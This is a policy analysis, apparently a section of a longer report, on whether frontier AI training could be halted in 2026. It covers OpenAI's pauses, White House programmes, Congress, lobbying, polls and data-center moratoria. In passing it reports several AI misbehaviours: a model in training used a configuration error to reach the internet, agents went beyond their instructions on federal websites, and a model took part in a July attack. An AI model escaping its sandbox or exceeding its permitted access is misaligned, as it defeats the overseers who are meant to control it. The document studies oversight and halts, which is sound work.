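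The second pause followed another escape. On 20 September, a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to a company report quoted in Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Training restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The wider pause may have been several days shorter than that, since it began only after OpenAI had stopped the first run.

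These pauses are good evidence that a frontier developer can stop its largest runs quickly when it wants to. OpenAI has since made stopping more routine. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and that staff must pause the run if they cannot rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. In November OpenAI said a central system could cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That speed would help a government, because the largest sites could finish a big run in about a day. In an emergency, deciding on the order and getting it to the company would take longer than carrying it out.

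The pauses are weaker evidence about whether all training can be halted. The August pause covered reinforcement learning, in which models act and use tools, and the company's September wording doesn't make clear whether it stopped only training "with tool-use". Pre-training involves no tools, so it may have continued throughout.

Outsiders also had little way to check whether OpenAI was training. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported the restart on 23 October, the day OpenAI announced it and about three weeks after training had resumed. A rival government relying on public statements would have spent most of October wrongly believing that training was still paused.

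### What the pauses cost and whether rivals joined

OpenAI has not said how much the pauses cost, but says the new security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring is the lasting expense, adding roughly 20 percent to the inference compute it covers. OpenAI does not plan to charge customers for the extra compute, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

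If half of the chips OpenAI had in December 2025, roughly the share it used for research and development, had stood idle for 11 days, the wasted hardware would have cost roughly $170 million, assuming the same price and four-year lifetime as in the earlier estimate for Colossus 2. The actual cost could be higher, because OpenAI has more chips now, or lower, because it could have moved idle chips to other work. A company of this size could afford that. A six-month pause at the same rate would waste nearly $3 billion, before counting lost sales.

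Lost time may matter more to the company than idle chips. If the best American models were three to six months ahead of the best Chinese ones, as DeepSeek's researchers reportedly thought, 11 days used up 6 to 12 percent of that lead. The gap between the company and its American rivals is smaller.

None of those rivals appears to have announced a matching pause. The Next Web reports that Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI were heading for stock market listings. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (The Korea Herald, 2026) reports that the heads of both companies had called for a slowdown. A company can hold both positions, because a general slowdown would disadvantage it much less than slowing down alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI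 "will act unilaterally in the meantime".

Such coordination is risky under antitrust law, because competitors that agree to hold back a product can be sued even if their motive is safety. The US government could remove much of this risk by sponsoring a voluntary agreement between them under the Defense Production Act, which would give them a defence against antitrust claims. It used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. A joint pause by five developers would be an unusual use of the Act, but it would require a much less expansive reading of the law than a compulsory halt. The administration does not seem to have tried this.

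### Early access to new models

The White House was much more willing to influence who could use a finished model. It had begun doing so before the July break-in, with the export licences for Anthropic's models. *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (Combs, 2026) reported that the White House's push for limits on the latest models was drawing criticism by the end of June.

The limits grew into a programme called Gold Eagle. Developers often give a few trusted organisations early access to models with strong hacking abilities, so that they can find and fix weaknesses in their own software before criminals get similar tools. Anthropic's scheme was called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI's was called Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 July that both companies now needed government approval for their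 lists of partners.

Accounts differ on whether the White House ordered companies to restrict access to their models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the White House called participation voluntary and that an official denied that it approves private companies' releases. The same report cites two unnamed people who said the administration was dictating access, and adds that the administration had asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. Companies wanting early access struggled to find out how the White House's whitelist worked, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*. A developer that needs export licences and federal contracts might find a White House request hard to refuse, so the difference between a request and an order may be small in practice.

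Gold Eagle aimed to get existing models to defenders first and did not restrict training. But it shows that officials can influence frontier developers quickly and without a new law when they are dealing with only two companies.

The administration also built a voluntary framework for testing models. It announced on 3 August that the framework was finished, but gave almost no details. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had seen a draft and submitted edits, according to Fortune (2026). Five Democratic senators complained in a letter about the government's "unpredictable approach". The White House had still not published the text in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence, took a leading role in the testing and wanted access to every model. The agency's deputy director did not say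 which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026).

There may be good reasons to keep some of this secret, since publishing a test of hacking ability could help developers train for it and help attackers choose a model. But outsiders then can't judge whether failing a test would have any consequences.

Meanwhile, the government was becoming a bigger customer of AI companies. Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, reported on 4 August that federal agencies could now use GPT-5.6, weeks after one of the GPT-5.6 models had taken part in the July attack. The next day, Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, described companies pitching safety measures to the White House to keep their federal contracts. In biology, the government used money to stop research. As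 a buyer, it could put similar pressure on AI companies, but its own agencies wanted the product.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In late September, President Trump made clear that he opposed slowing AI training. OpenAI had just disclosed that some of its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites, although they obtained no secret information. After meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and agreeing with him to share information on AI dangers, Trump told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". He said that people wanted to stop American progress because the country was far ahead of China.

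On 29 September the heads of America's largest AI companies met Trump at the White House, and six companies signed an accord with him. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026), an executive order issued the same day bound only federal agencies and was meant to rename artificial intelligence "super intelligence".

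Trump has called the accord "morally binding". That may have some influence on chief executives who signed it in front of him, but a regulator cannot enforce the accord. Microsoft and Amazon, which own much of the hardware that OpenAI and Anthropic train on, did not sign it.

Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to decide what the government should do about AI. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) presents the force as a follow-up to the White House meeting. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its members include the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. It must report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's responsibilities, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026).

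The group's 120-day deadline runs from 15 October, when it adopted its charter, to 12 February 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the group commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches and hacks. The leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". But participants at the meeting discussed no new laws or rules that could back up this warning.

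The main steps between June and October fit into one table:

| Date in 2026 | Step | What it affected | Ordered or voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| June and July | Limits on access, then Gold Eagle | Early release of new models | Voluntary according to the White House; others dispute this |
| 3 August | Framework for testing models | Testing by the government | Voluntary |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI's first pause | Some training | OpenAI's own decision |
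| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI's second pause | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | OpenAI's own decision |
| 29 September | White House accord | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | Voluntary |
| 29 September | Executive order | What federal agencies call AI | Ordered, for agencies only |
| 15 October | Super Intelligence Force charter | Incident reporting and a study of risks | No new rules |

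Training stopped only where OpenAI itself decided to stop it. The reporting system could still matter for a future halt, because officials would have more options if they learned of an escape within hours rather than weeks later.

It is hard to know how much OpenAI's pauses reduced the pressure for a government order. A government has less reason to force a company to stop if the company has already stopped. The biologists' voluntary moratorium of 1974 also came before any official rules. If OpenAI had refused to pause in September, Trump might have had to choose between backing the company and restraining it. His remarks suggest that he would have backed it, though he made them after an escape that did little harm.

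### Congress and the November elections

Congress did no more to restrict training than the White House did. On 30 September, the day after the accord, Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, blocked an AI bill. Semafor had doubted that a deal was possible, since Congress struggles to pass even uncontroversial laws and divisions among Republicans had already defeated a 2025 attempt to override state AI laws. Stronger bills followed, some of which would cover training, but none was close to passing by early December. California sued OpenAI instead.

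Even politicians who were alarmed by AI tended to focus on the release of models rather than their training. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the top Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, made AI central to his re-election campaign. His bill would test frontier models before deployment and create a voluntary system for reporting incidents, according to IAPP, the association of privacy professionals. In a draft speech in July he wrote that the effects of AI could be catastrophic, but also that "we're not putting this genie back in the bottle".

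Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Transformer analyzed the results and found that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but it judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. The election therefore improved the prospects for binding rules from 2027, but it gave no one a clear mandate to stop training.

### Why a concentrated industry is hard to restrain

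The leaders of American AI are few enough to fit around one White House table, as they did in September. This makes a halt practical, because officials know whom to call and need only a few companies to obey. It also makes the industry politically effective, because a few rich companies with similar interests can organise more easily than thousands of small ones, and each stands to gain enough from a favourable rule to pay for its own lobbying.

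The AI industry's political spending is large by political standards but small for the industry. Leading the Future, a campaign fund that opposes strict state rules on AI, raised about $125 million in 2025, which would cover about a third of one percent of the computing hardware in a site the size of Colossus 2. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Ordinary lobbying costs less. In 2024, Meta spent about $24 million on federal lobbying on all subjects, and OpenAI spent less than $2 million.

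Executives can also get meetings that most critics cannot. After the July break-in, Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, arranged to meet Warner, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat*. The article says that the escape was awkward for a company asking for lighter regulation, and that Nvidia focuses much of its effort in Washington on export rules.

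Shareholders also help protect AI companies from a halt on training. JPMorgan's Michael Cembalest calculated in September 2025 that AI-related companies had produced about 75 percent of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT launched in late 2022. A long halt could reduce the value of those companies and of many Americans' pensions. A president who measures success by the stock market would see share prices fall within hours, but would not see any disaster the halt prevented.

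In 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, so a halt would slow work that the military wants. But the Pentagon has also been willing to put severe pressure on a frontier developer, although in that case it wanted fewer restrictions on the technology. In early 2026 it declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

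The AI industry is divided over regulation, which weakens the idea that its money will always block a halt. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports stronger AI safeguards. Transformer judged that groups favouring safety rules did well in November, while the industry's groups did poorly. OpenAI now asks for binding national rules and says it will promote international standards for "determining when and how development should slow or stop", even if this slows the progress of its models.

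OpenAI's public request for rules that bind everyone would be awkward to take back after a disaster, and officials could use it to demand that the company accept a halt. The request also fits OpenAI's commercial interest, since its own pauses gave its rivals time, and critics can fairly suspect that companies ask for rules they expect to write themselves.

### What polls can show

Polls suggest that Americans would accept slower AI development. In a 2023 YouGov survey for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 72 percent of voters wanted to slow AI development down and 8 percent wanted to speed it up. In 2025, Gallup found that 80 percent of adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Later that year, a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, found that 64 percent thought superhuman AI should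 not be built until scientists had proved it safe, or should never be built.

All three polls came before the 2026 incidents, which probably did not increase support for fast development. The polls are less useful for predicting how long a halt would last, because respondents can support a slowdown without facing its consequences. A real halt might lower share prices and shrink the US lead over China, and politicians would remind voters of both. Many voters also cared more about other subjects. A disaster could change that very quickly, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power, but Congress and the White House would still have to act on the change in public opinion.

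### Campaigns against data centers

Local campaigns have been more successful at stopping data center construction than anyone has been at stopping AI training. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, counted $64 billion of American projects that local groups helped block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion in the next three months. In August 2025, the city of St. Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year moratorium on new data centers.

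Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium in March 2026, before the July incidents. Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) describes a growing local backlash over energy and land, and presents the proposal as dividing Democrats. The White House wanted Congress to protect households from higher power bills.

A moratorium on new data centers would not halt training, because the roughly 100 large sites already in service could keep training models, and a developer could make room for bigger runs by moving other work elsewhere. It would also block data centers meant only for inference, which a training halt is supposed to spare. The biggest sites take up to two years to build, so a moratorium would start to limit the size of frontier training runs only in about 2028, unless developers built in the Gulf or Southeast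 Asia instead.

The campaigns give opponents of fast AI development a large group of people with an immediate reason to care, which a compute ceiling lacks. Most of these people are worried about electricity prices, water, noise or farmland. A developer could win many of them over by paying for its own power plant and moving to a less crowded county, where it could train whatever it liked.
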